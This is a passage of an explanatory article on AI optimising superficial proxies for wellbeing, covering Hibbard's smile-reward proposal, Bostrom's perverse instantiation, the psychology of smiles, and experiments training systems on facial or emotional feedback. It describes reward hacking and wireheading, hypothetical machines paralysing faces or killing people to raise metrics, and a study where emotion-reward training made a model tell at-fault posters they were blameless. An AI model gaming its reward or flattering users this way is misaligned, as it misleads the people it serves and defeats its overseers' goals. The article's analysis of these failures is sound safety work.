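# Maximising Smiles: Superficial Proxies for Human Wellbeing as a Failure of AI Optimisation

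## What the failure is, and where the smile example comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot directly observe how well a person's life is going, so developers who want it to make people happy have to give it something it can measure, such as how often people smile or how highly they rate its answers. The failure occurs when the system gets very good at raising that measure while people end up no better off, or much worse off. Philosophers and computer scientists often illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to make people smile. Something close to that example began as a serious proposal for keeping AI safe.

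The proposal came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard predicted that people would build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines much more intelligent than people shortly after. To make these machines safe, he wanted to give them the right emotions. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate values. People's happiness would reinforce what the machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard called the resulting emotion love, and wanted it to be unconditional and extend to everyone.

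Hibbard was trying to solve a problem with using rules to control intelligent machines. In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had given his fictional robots three laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought no such list could control a very intelligent machine, because laws are ambiguous and someone has to judge how they apply. He disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In a follow-up paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argued that there is no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, and that the complexity of the cases will overwhelm human judges. A machine that valued human happiness for its own sake, he argued, would have no reason to look for loopholes.

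Hibbard saw some of the dangers in his own scheme. A machine that maximised average human happiness as a single number might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where a child needs it. He wanted the machines to respond to present happiness, predict future happiness, and consider measures such as health. He also thought it very dangerous to give them any values in their own interest. Even a wish for human company could be a risk, since some people prefer to be alone. In the column, he did not consider how many things besides happiness can produce a happy face. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) conceded that the design might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness.

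### From a life to a number

Hibbard's design uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a number, the *reward*, that makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, described the method as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. The designer supplies the motive by deciding what earns reward, and the machine finds the means. This is useful because nobody knows how to write down every way of making people happy, although it leaves the machine without a list of ways to avoid.

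Rewards often arrive long after the behaviour that earned them, and the machine does many other things in between. To handle this, Hibbard proposed a simulator that would predict the likely results of an action. The machine would learn from the predicted happiness, weighing immediate gratification against long-term happiness. The simulator deals with the delay but does less to settle what "happiness" means, because a machine that learned what happiness is from faces and voices will predict future faces and voices.

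Designs of this kind rely on a chain of five links. Each link after the first is a proxy for the one before it, and each can fail in its own way.

1. *A life going well.* Designers who care about many lives have to add them up somehow, and they can do it badly. If they take the average, the figure rises when an unhappy person dies.
2. *A feeling.* A person may feel fulfilled with nothing behind the feeling. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) raises the possibility of inducing a convincing sense of fulfilment in people who have done and shared none of the things that used to make it worthwhile.
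3. *An expression.* A waiter smiles at a table of rude customers.
4. *A sensor reading.* Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the case of a machine that earns reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and that may learn to stare at photographs. Photographs of smiling people would do just as well.
5. *A reward.* A machine with access to its own workings might skip the world altogether and set its reward variable to the maximum, a failure that *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) and many other works call wireheading.

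Engineers may find ways to stop cameras from mistaking photographs for people and machines from overwriting their reward variables. Even then, the machine would still be trying to produce expressions rather than wellbeing. Petersen suggests that reward signals from several perceptual routes might be harder to game than one. Hibbard's design already used the face, the voice and the body. But all three record outward behaviour, and a drug or implant that acts on the brain could change them together.

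Smiles, camera readings and rewards all serve here as *proxies*, measurable quantities that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. A proxy for wellbeing that an outsider can see or record, such as a smile or a thumbs-up, is a *surface sign*. Proxies can be useful. A thermometer is usually a good guide to whether a child is ill, but a child who wants to miss an exam may hold it against a radiator. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody makes it a target.

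How much worth a proxy loses depends in part on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a process searches for high values of its target (for example, how many options it tries). A machine that can only choose among a hundred remarks will get its smiles from the funniest one, and its audience will probably enjoy the joke. If the same machine can also use drugs and surgery, the surest way to get a smile may have very little to do with enjoyment. The target is the same in both cases, but the machine's good behaviour when it can only tell jokes is weak evidence of how it would behave with drugs and surgery. In *Magical Categories*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined such a search filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces, a scenario Hibbard dismissed as drama.

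### Bostrom's literal-minded machine

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The idea is old, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, cites the genies of folklore and King Midas as examples. Bostrom's contribution was to show how hard it is to fix the problem by rewording the goal.

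The first goal is "make us smile". John Danaher, in a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains why it looks harmless. A programmer who hears it thinks of funny jokes, because human habits of thought filter out most of the other possibilities. A superintelligent machine may have no such filter. Paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a constant beaming smile meets the goal more fully than jokes do, since the effect of a joke wears off. If the programmers then forbid the machine to interfere directly with facial muscles, it can produce the same smiles by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

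Bostrom then gives up on goals about facial expressions, which look unpromising however they are worded, and tries a goal about the feeling itself, "make us happy". The perverse instantiation of this goal is to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists this example alongside the paralysed faces. Paralysing people's faces would not satisfy the new goal, but most readers find the electrodes no better.

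A machine can know what its makers want without being disposed to provide it. Bostrom agrees that a machine this clever might understand what the programmers meant. But its goal refers to happiness, not to what they had in mind when they wrote it, so the machine would treat their intentions as one more piece of information to use in pursuing that goal.

Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that the notion is vague because the word "intention" is vague. People want to use AI largely because it finds solutions that its designers had not thought of and so could not have intended. If every such solution counted as a violation, a painless new cure for a disease would be perverse. This is a fair objection to defining the fault by intention alone. It has less force against the smile example, because we can say what is missing there without describing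 the designers' plans in detail. Hardly anyone wants smiles for their own sake; people want what smiles are usually a sign of, and paralysis does not provide it.

Danaher mentions a different complaint from the critic Richard Loosemore, that the argument assumes a style of AI developers need not adopt. Danaher is unsure what standard to apply to such remote possibilities. The examples show that a goal permits a certain outcome, but not how likely a real system is to reach it. Bostrom's reasoning about a machine with one fixed, explicit goal also does not automatically apply to a machine that learned its habits in training.

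### What smiles are a sign of

To say what the paralysed face lacks, we need some idea of what wellbeing is. In philosophy, the word means what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), contrasts it with wealth, which is valuable only as a means. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* acknowledges that this classification has become standard, though it argues against it.

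Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, only a pleasure's duration and intensity matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this version with a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels very faint pleasure and can live as long as one likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster has the better life if it lives long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

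Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. Economists adopted this view because choices can reveal desires, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. The view runs into difficulty when desires can be manipulated. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for itself every morning. If satisfying more desires always makes a life better, people have a reason to become addicted to this drug. A common solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

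Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics call this elitist because it seems to imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed items benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

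The paralysed face is a failure on all of these accounts. It involves no pleasure and very likely much terror, almost nobody wants it, and it adds nothing to anyone's knowledge or friendships. One can therefore accept the smile example without choosing a theory of wellbeing, but the electrode example does require a choice. The list theorist can object that a person under constant stimulation has lost nearly everything on the list except pleasure. The desire theorist can object that most people want to do things with their lives, although this objection weakens if the current also removes every desire except the desire for more current.

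The case is harder for a hedonist, as a thought experiment from forty years before Bostrom's book shows. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give a person any experience at all. Someone in the machine would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because people want to do certain things and to be a certain way, and the experience of doing them is only part of what they want. His machine offers far more than Bostrom's electrodes, which supply pleasure without the experience of writing a novel or making a friend. Anyone who refuses the machine therefore has even more reason to refuse the electrodes, but a hedonist has to explain what is wrong with either.

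One explanation is that *pleasure centre* may be the wrong name for where the electrodes go. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* cites experiments in which mice with raised levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, worked harder for sweet food without liking it any more when they got it. An electrode that acted on the same system could leave people with cravings but not especially happy, and a hedonist would rightly call that a failure. But this objection applies only to crude electrodes, and a superintelligent machine could presumably build better ones.

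John Stuart Mill offered hedonists another way out. He held that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. On this view, the electrodes would provide a lot of pleasure, but of low quality. The usual reply is that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, then something besides pleasantness contributes to its value, and the view is no longer quite hedonism.

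The reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers strongest accepts that the experience machine seems repellent and then explains the feeling away. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game. People who believe that reading and friendship matter for their own sake get more pleasure, so the belief is useful even if it is false. This is a respectable defence of hedonism, and the encyclopedia warns against dismissing the theory after a quick run through Nozick's example. But it doesn't help anyone object to the electrodes, because it treats people's horror as a useful habit and gives no reason to think it correct. A machine that can switch pleasure on also removes the difficulty of chasing it directly. A hedonist who gives this reply and believes that the electrodes work therefore seems bound to accept them.

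Aliman and Kester propose to avoid the electrodes by aiming at something broader than happiness. They cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's account of wellbeing, which includes engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement as well as positive emotion, and they find it implausible that a person with a paralysed face or a wired brain would score well on it. But they do not think this is enough, because a machine told to "make all people flourish" could kill everyone, leaving no one who fails to flourish. It could also carry out a secret genocide until the few people who remain in later generations, unaware of it, are all doing well. Aliman and Kester attribute these cases to a measure that rates only how things turn out for whoever is alive at the end and ignores what people living now think of how that outcome is reached.

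## How well a smile measures happiness

Hibbard's plan for machines to learn about happiness largely from faces depends on the link between feelings and expressions. Psychologists have studied that link since Charles Darwin wrote about it in 1872. Their results give a rough idea of how much a smile reveals about happiness before anyone tries to produce more smiles.

Many people, and many companies that sell emotion-reading software, assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) criticises the research behind this assumption for relying on posed faces and for confusing what people's faces do during an emotion with how observers read those faces. If a hundred observers agree that a photograph of a grinning man shows happiness, their agreement shows how people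 read a grin, but the man may have been smiling because a photographer told him to.

### What people's faces do when they feel good

To study unscripted facial expressions, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 young Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and describe times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Participants then watched their recordings and picked out the two to five seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, which gave 3,541 clips. Software coded the facial movements in each clip. The researchers kept only the ten movements on which the software agreed well enough with a trained human coder, including the upward pull of the lip corners that makes a smile.

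Smiling was distinctive of eight of the emotions: amusement, elation, excitement, positive surprise, schadenfreude, sensory pleasure, tenderness and triumph. Nine others had distinctive movements that did not include a smile. Hope and inspiration went with raised eyebrows, for example, and determination with a raised chin. The remaining five had no distinctive movement. These were admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected, and *amae*, a Japanese word for the comfort of depending on someone indulgent.

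Hopeful and grateful people smile too. A "distinctive" movement here is one that appeared more often with a particular emotion than across all the clips. The researchers made this comparison because some movements are common whatever a person feels. Smiles appeared in 89% of the amusement clips, which was 21% above the overall rate, so the overall rate was about 74% (0.89 ÷ 1.21). Since the eight "smiling" emotions all had rates between 80% and 89%, the other fourteen must have averaged a little under 70%. People therefore usually smiled with nearly every good feeling in the study, and only somewhat more often with some than with others.

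This is fairly good news for the proxy, but the participants chose their own most expressive moments, so 74% is probably much higher than the rate at which contented people smile in ordinary life. Smiles also do little to distinguish one good feeling from another, and schadenfreude produced about as many as tenderness. Manokara and colleagues suggest that smiles may be characteristic of aroused pleasures in the present moment, whereas hope concerns the future and gratitude the past. If they are right, counting smiles would slightly overvalue amusement and undervalue hope. The differences are small, though, and the study compared good feelings only with each other, so it has no evidence on how often people smile when they feel bad.

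Older studies, when pooled, show a much weaker link between emotions and facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined research on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise to measure how often each emotion came with the face that theorists expect. When they counted only full expressions, the average co-occurrence was .13, or about 13 in every 100 episodes. It rose to .23 when they also counted partial expressions. In studies that measured intensity, the average correlation between the strength of the feeling and that of the expression was .30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces.

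These averages cover six emotions, and happiness includes several different feelings. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein et al., 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found a close match between amusement and smiling in several of them. For other positive emotions, such as joy, the match was only low to moderate. The Dutch clips fit this pattern, since amusement had the highest smile rate. People usually show it when they find something funny, but they can be very glad about a new job or a friend's recovery without smiling.

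Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied to these figures in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drawing the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the pooled results published in social and personality psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness, along with studies that compare a person's face and feelings across several occasions. They argued that including these studies would make the association larger still.

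The two sides disagree partly about what "reliably" means. The critics are right that feelings and facial expressions go together more than chance would predict, and the link is strong by the standards of their field. But a correlation of .30 means that differences in expression account for only about 9% of the differences in reported feeling, which is too little for a smile to be a good measure of how someone feels.

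The argument about which studies to include affects estimates of what a machine could learn from smiles. Some people smile at almost everything and others at almost nothing, which blurs comparisons between people. A system that has watched one user for months could learn that user's usual expression and detect departures from it. Studies that follow the same person over time are closer to this situation, so the pooled averages may understate what such a system could learn.

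### How often a smile means happiness

So far the question has been how often happy people smile. Someone who sees a smile needs to know something else, namely how often a smiling person is happy. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence on faces and emotions, call this a reverse inference, because it runs from the visible effect back to a hidden cause. The two probabilities can be very different. Bayes' theorem relates them:

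P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) ÷ P(smile)

In an invented example, a camera photographs someone at 1,000 moments in a week. The person is happy at 300 of them and smiles at 60% of those, or 180. How well a smile indicates happiness depends on how often the person also smiles at the other 700 moments.

| Smiles when not happy | Number of such smiles | Chance that a smile means happiness |
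|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 35 | 180 out of 215, or 84% |
| 20% of the time | 140 | 180 out of 320, or 56% |
| 60% of the time | 420 | 180 out of 600, or 30% |

The person smiles equally often when happy in all three rows. In the last row, a smile is worthless as evidence because the chance that a smiling person is happy is 30%, the same as it would be if we hadn't seen the smile. The result also depends on how happy the person is in general. With the habits in the middle row, somebody who was happy at 700 of the 1,000 moments would smile at 420 of them and at 60 of the others, so a smile would mean happiness 88% of the time. A smile is therefore less likely to mean happiness in a miserable person than in a cheerful one, which is a problem for a machine whose main job is to help miserable people.

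We can't tell which row describes real life without knowing how often people smile when they are not happy. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies of how faces move during emotions do not report this figure. They list the specificity of the expected expressions in adults, meaning how rarely those expressions appear without the matching emotion, as unknown. They conclude that faces carry information, but its meaning varies too much with context for anyone to infer an emotion from a pattern of facial movements.

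People can smile while they are frustrated. In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, Hoque and Picard (2011) first asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience to a camera and show their frustration. About 90% of them did not smile. The researchers then asked 27 graduate students to fill in an online form designed to frustrate them. It rejected the date for being in the wrong format without having specified one, prevented the students from copying text between screens, and included nearly impossible puzzles. It also displayed a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, followed by a prompt to look at the camera and explain why they had been so slow. The researchers excluded three students who had guessed the trick. About 90% of the other 24 smiled, although they reported being significantly frustrated.

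Nearly all the students also smiled when they later told a funny story, which puts this experiment close to the bottom row of the table. People could not distinguish the smiles either. Each of 12 judges scored at or below chance when shown eight still pictures of smiling participants, half of them frustrated and half delighted. The students were alone in the room, so politeness probably doesn't explain why they smiled when frustrated. Hoque and Picard wondered whether they were smiling to cope. This was a small group from a single university in a situation designed to annoy them, so 90% is not a reliable general rate, but the experiment does show that smiles can be almost as common in frustration as in delight.

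### Posed, polite and Duchenne smiles

Some kinds of smile may indicate happiness better than others. People produce a *posed* smile on purpose, often because someone has asked for one. A *polite* smile smooths a conversation and may be half automatic. A *Duchenne* smile, named after the nineteenth-century French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne, lifts the mouth, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes. Psychologists long thought of it as the sign of real enjoyment. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) called the eye movement the best documented marker of an enjoyment smile, and cited studies in which it appeared more often in situations meant to be pleasant than in unpleasant ones.

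Duchenne smiles, which reach the eyes, are not a dependable marker of happiness, so engineers cannot solve the problem by telling their machines to ignore all other smiles. People can make a Duchenne smile deliberately when they are not happy, and Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that it often signals friendliness or submission instead. It is also often missing when we would expect it. They describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

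Professional actors also smile when portraying emotions other than happiness. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Happiness was one of only three emotions, out of thirteen, that the actors portrayed with even moderate reliability and specificity. But one group of very similar faces, all with raised cheeks, tightened eyelids and lifted lip corners, came from scenarios about interest, pride and surprise as well as happiness.

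The timing of a smile may be a better clue to happiness than its shape. In the form-filling experiment, smiles of delight tended to build gradually to a peak, while smiles of frustration often came and went as brief spikes. A few students smiled in much the same way in both conditions. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, went on to study whether these patterns could separate the two. A system that analyses video therefore has more information than one that analyses still images, though people could learn to imitate the slower smile if they had a reason to.

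### Whether a produced smile is empty

Even a smile produced on demand might do a person some good. Darwin noticed that expressing an emotion freely seems to strengthen it and that holding it in seems to soften it. *When You're Smiling* explains that psychologists call this the facial feedback hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, smiles cause happiness as well as result from it, so a machine that got people to smile would help them a little by that alone.

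The best-known evidence came from Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper, who found that people rated cartoons as funnier when they held a pen in their mouths in a way that made them smile without noticing. Neuroscience News describes a replication with 1,894 participants that did not find the effect. The replicators stressed that this does not refute the general hypothesis, since they tested only one way of producing a smile and one kind of judgement. A person who chooses to smile may still feel slightly better for it. But an effect that so large a study can miss is unlikely to be big, and it would do little to console someone whose face a machine had paralysed.

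### How good the proxy is before anyone optimises it

Facial expressions are a much better measure of a group's average feelings than of one person's. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotional videos. From viewers' facial movements, the researchers could accurately predict the average experience of each video. Individual viewers varied a great deal, and many expressions were subtler in Japan, so a smile detector tuned to Americans might underrate a Japanese audience's enjoyment. The predictions also used facial movements other than smiles. Still, counting smiles is a reasonable way to find out which of two comedy clips an audience prefers, or which of a drawing program's sketches people like.

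A single smile is weak evidence of happiness unless the observer also knows the situation and the person's habits. It is even weaker evidence of how well the person's life is going, because the feelings that show most reliably on the face are brief ones such as amusement. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of individual differences, but it cannot correct an error that they all share. For example, nearly all of Hoque and Picard's students smiled after struggling with the rigged form, so a company that judged the form by its users' smiles would have kept it.

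## Machines and workplaces that made smiles the target

Engineers have built several small machines that learn from people's faces, roughly as Hibbard proposed. One drew pictures, one played a video game and one drove a simulated car, but none was built to make people happy. Their designers used smiles because a webcam can record them without people having to rate anything. Some employers have also made smiles a target by scoring how their staff smile at customers.

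### A drawing program that learned from faces

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) began with Sketch RNN, a neural network that had learned to draw animals and everyday objects from a large collection of human sketches. It compresses each drawing into a list of 128 numbers, called a *latent vector*, and can turn such a list back into pen strokes, so changing the numbers changes the drawing.

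Before the training, the researchers needed to know which facial expressions go with liking a sketch. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches while software read their faces through a webcam. When viewing better-rated sketches, people showed more contentment (a correlation of .58) and amusement (.55), both of which involve smiling. They also showed less concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41).

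1. Sketch RNN drew 334 sketches from random latent vectors. As 28 people looked at them, the software scored the strength of each expression against that person's own average.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learned to predict these scores from the latent vector alone.
3. A third network, the generator, learned to shift a random vector so that the discriminator predicted more amusement and contentment, and less concentration and sadness. A gate controlled how far the vector could move from where it started.

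Nobody looks at any sketches in the third step. The generator raises the discriminator's prediction about viewers' faces. The discriminator had learned to make that prediction from fewer than 70 examples of each kind of drawing, so the researchers had to check whether real faces would match it.

When 76 people saw sketches from the old and new versions in random order, all four expressions moved slightly in the intended direction, but only the rise in amusement and the fall in sadness were statistically significant. In a second test, which did not measure facial expressions, 79 people chose which of two sketches they preferred. They chose the new version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. This is the better evidence because it does not depend on the facial expressions used to improve the generator. The new version's rhinoceroses were usually recognisable, whereas the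 original's were often no better than scribbles.

The cats are harder to judge. The new version drew them with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. A big face with whiskers makes a scribble easier to recognise as a cat, so part of the change was probably better drawing. The smile doesn't make the drawing look more like a cat, though, and people may have smiled back at it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports possible evidence that people similarly gave a robot more positive feedback because it was cute. The paper tried a correction that compared people's feedback with a separate score for the robot's actions, and turned some of the praise into criticism when people kept praising bad moves.

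Jaques and colleagues also noticed smiles that had nothing to do with the quality of the drawing. People smiled at the idea of an AI making sketches and at their own faces in the webcam feed, and one person beamed at a scribble. The generator couldn't cause these smiles, so they added noise to its data but gave it nothing to exploit. If it had also controlled the webcam window, showing people their own faces might have produced more smiles than drawing well.

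### Trainers who performed for the camera

People who teach a machine by pressing buttons soon press them less often. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether facial expressions could replace the missing feedback. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some of the visitors that their facial expressions would also train the program. Only the key presses did, because software could not yet read faces well enough in a busy museum. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked their program against those of the family or friends they had come with.

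The researchers kept the data from 498 people. They trained a network to identify, from two seconds of video, which of the two keys a person had pressed. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What the trainers had been told or shown | Correct guesses from the face |
|---|---|
| Neither | 66% |
| That their faces would count | 70% |
| The leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Trainers who believed that their faces counted moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attributed to exaggeration. The leaderboard also made faces livelier, without any instruction to perform, so real excitement probably contributed. Software can read an exaggerated smile more easily, but the smile has become a deliberate signal to the machine. That is fine for teaching Mario to jump, but it is a problem for Hibbard's plan, in which faces were supposed to reveal how people feel, because anyone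 who knows that a machine is counting smiles has a reason to fake one.

To see whether a program could learn from faces alone, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions with the network's guesses in place of the trainers' keypresses. In three of the four groups, the program did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with the most readable faces, it scored around 10 points. Perfect readings of praise and criticism would have given it about 20, and finishing a level is worth 100. Even the real keypresses did not always raise the score, which fell when many trainers began teaching Mario to do things that earned no points, like picking up mushrooms. In that case, the game's score was a poor proxy for what the trainers wanted, and their reactions were a better guide.

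In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's reactions without asking them to perform any. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned them six dollars for each passenger, and lost them one dollar for hitting a roadblock and five for hitting a parked car. They knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. Smiles made up a large share of these reactions but were not strongly associated with gains or losses. Nods and frowning eyebrows were more informative. Cui and colleagues point out that this contradicts several earlier studies that treated smiles as approval, including the museum experiment.

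The experimenters' own system did not assume that any expression was good. It learned what reactions meant by comparing the whole face and the movements of the head with the money at stake. When ten new people watched the taxi and the system adjusted its driving to their reactions, nine of the ten sessions went better than random driving would have. This is a sensible way to find out what a face means, but it only works for tasks where somebody already knows which outcomes are good. The experimenters knew because they had set the taxi's payoffs themselves, whereas nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for how well a person's life is going.

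### A car that steers by predicted smiles

In Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Learning General Representations*, smiles serve a different purpose. Five people drove around a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each, with no instruction except to explore, while a webcam recorded their smiles. A network learned to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to be smiling. The researchers added this prediction to a driving program that had learned to imitate one human driver. At each moment the car chose, from five steering angles, the angle *a* with the highest value of

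f(a) + 6 × h(a)

where f(a) is how strongly the imitation program favours the angle and h(a) is the smile that the network predicts for looking in that direction. The researchers chose the weight of 6 by trying out different values.

The average drive before a collision rose from 53 to 80 seconds, and the area covered per drive from 727 to 1,059 square metres. Collisions fell from 38 to 27. These are more or less three measures of the same result, since the cars moved at a constant speed for a fixed total of 2,000 seconds, and a car that crashes less often goes further on each drive. The area covered per second fell slightly. The drivers may have smiled more when the way ahead was clear, in which case the network had learned to roughly detect open space. The comparison cars drove at random, straight ahead or by imitation alone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether another signal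 of open space would have worked as well.

The car does not please anyone, because it has no passengers and the five drivers smiled before it set off. Zadok and colleagues write that they were not trying to model why people smile. They did not need to for their purpose, because they could use collisions to check independently whether the predictions were useful.

### From smiles to other reactions

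Later researchers have also trained machines on reactions that people give without meaning to, though often reactions other than smiles. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects around obstacles using signals decoded from people's brains. It did about as well as an arm trained with a detailed, hand-written reward.

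Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers. A system given only the text picked the reader's preferred answer about 55% of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Such data is attractive because few people rate answers voluntarily; Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1 to 3% of users. They expect future assistants to use facial expressions as well. Hume AI already sells something similar for the voice. Its *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice interface that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The advertisement gives error rates for tasks such as judging the quality of support calls, but no figures on whether users end up happier.

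Other researchers have replaced the person with a simulation. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a dialogue system that gets a reward of +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether its reply leaves a simulated user in a positive, neutral or negative mood. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated the user with a language model that has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The chatbot's instructions are to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

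After this training, a small language model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial systems of the time. A large gain was likely because the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training. The model praised people more and responded more to their hidden feelings, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues call this a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. In their favour, a separate AI judge found that the trained models had improved on all five skills it assessed, including suggesting workable solutions. But a simulated user's emotion score cannot show whether a reply helped or was merely nice to hear.

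### Whether pleasing people makes a machine safer

Jaques and colleagues generalised from their small drawing program, arguing that an AI agent motivated by the satisfaction people express "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". The argument has some merit, because a home assistant that detects an angry tone of voice can stop doing whatever caused it, whereas one with a fixed reward would carry on.

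The sketches do not test the claim, however. The program could only draw, and even its worst drawings harmed nobody, so it would have looked equally safe with almost any reward. The car did become safer in that it crashed less, but it had no one on board to satisfy. A proper test needs a machine that can choose between pleasing people and serving their interests when the two conflict.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment using the emotion reward from *RLVER*. In the original training, 24.6% of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers retrained the same small language model several times, varying this share from zero to 50%. They then showed each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum readers had judged half of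 the posters to be at fault.

Before training, the model told about 34% of the posters at fault that they were not to blame. This figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training. Asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong hardly helped. In the versions trained with validation-seekers, the rise was about 11 points for posters who asked for this and 13 for those who did not. These versions were as good as before at distinguishing posters who were at fault from those who were not, but they were more likely to side with either.

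This counts against the safety claim, since people who have behaved badly and ask for the truth have an interest in hearing it. But the emotion reward was not enough to cause the problem, because the model stayed at its starting level when none of the simulated users wanted validation. When the researchers replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation, the problem shrank somewhat but remained. What the users wanted to hear mattered most. An agent that learns from people's satisfaction therefore seems about as safe as the things that satisfy them. The main experiment used one small model and no real users, but Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released models with similar training, and five showed the same tendency.

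### Shop assistants with smile scores

Employers who reward smiles are usually trying to satisfy someone other than the person smiling. A shop, for example, wants its assistants to smile so that its customers will be contented. Lu (2024), in *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles, speech tones*, reports that the supermarket chain Aeon had begun using an AI system called "Mr Smile" in its 240 shops to assess and standardise its employees' smiles. The system analyses more than 450 elements, including facial expressions. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully*, it is a training tool that marks an assistant's greeting out of 100 and keeps a running total from day to day. Aeon planned to give certificates to employees who did well.

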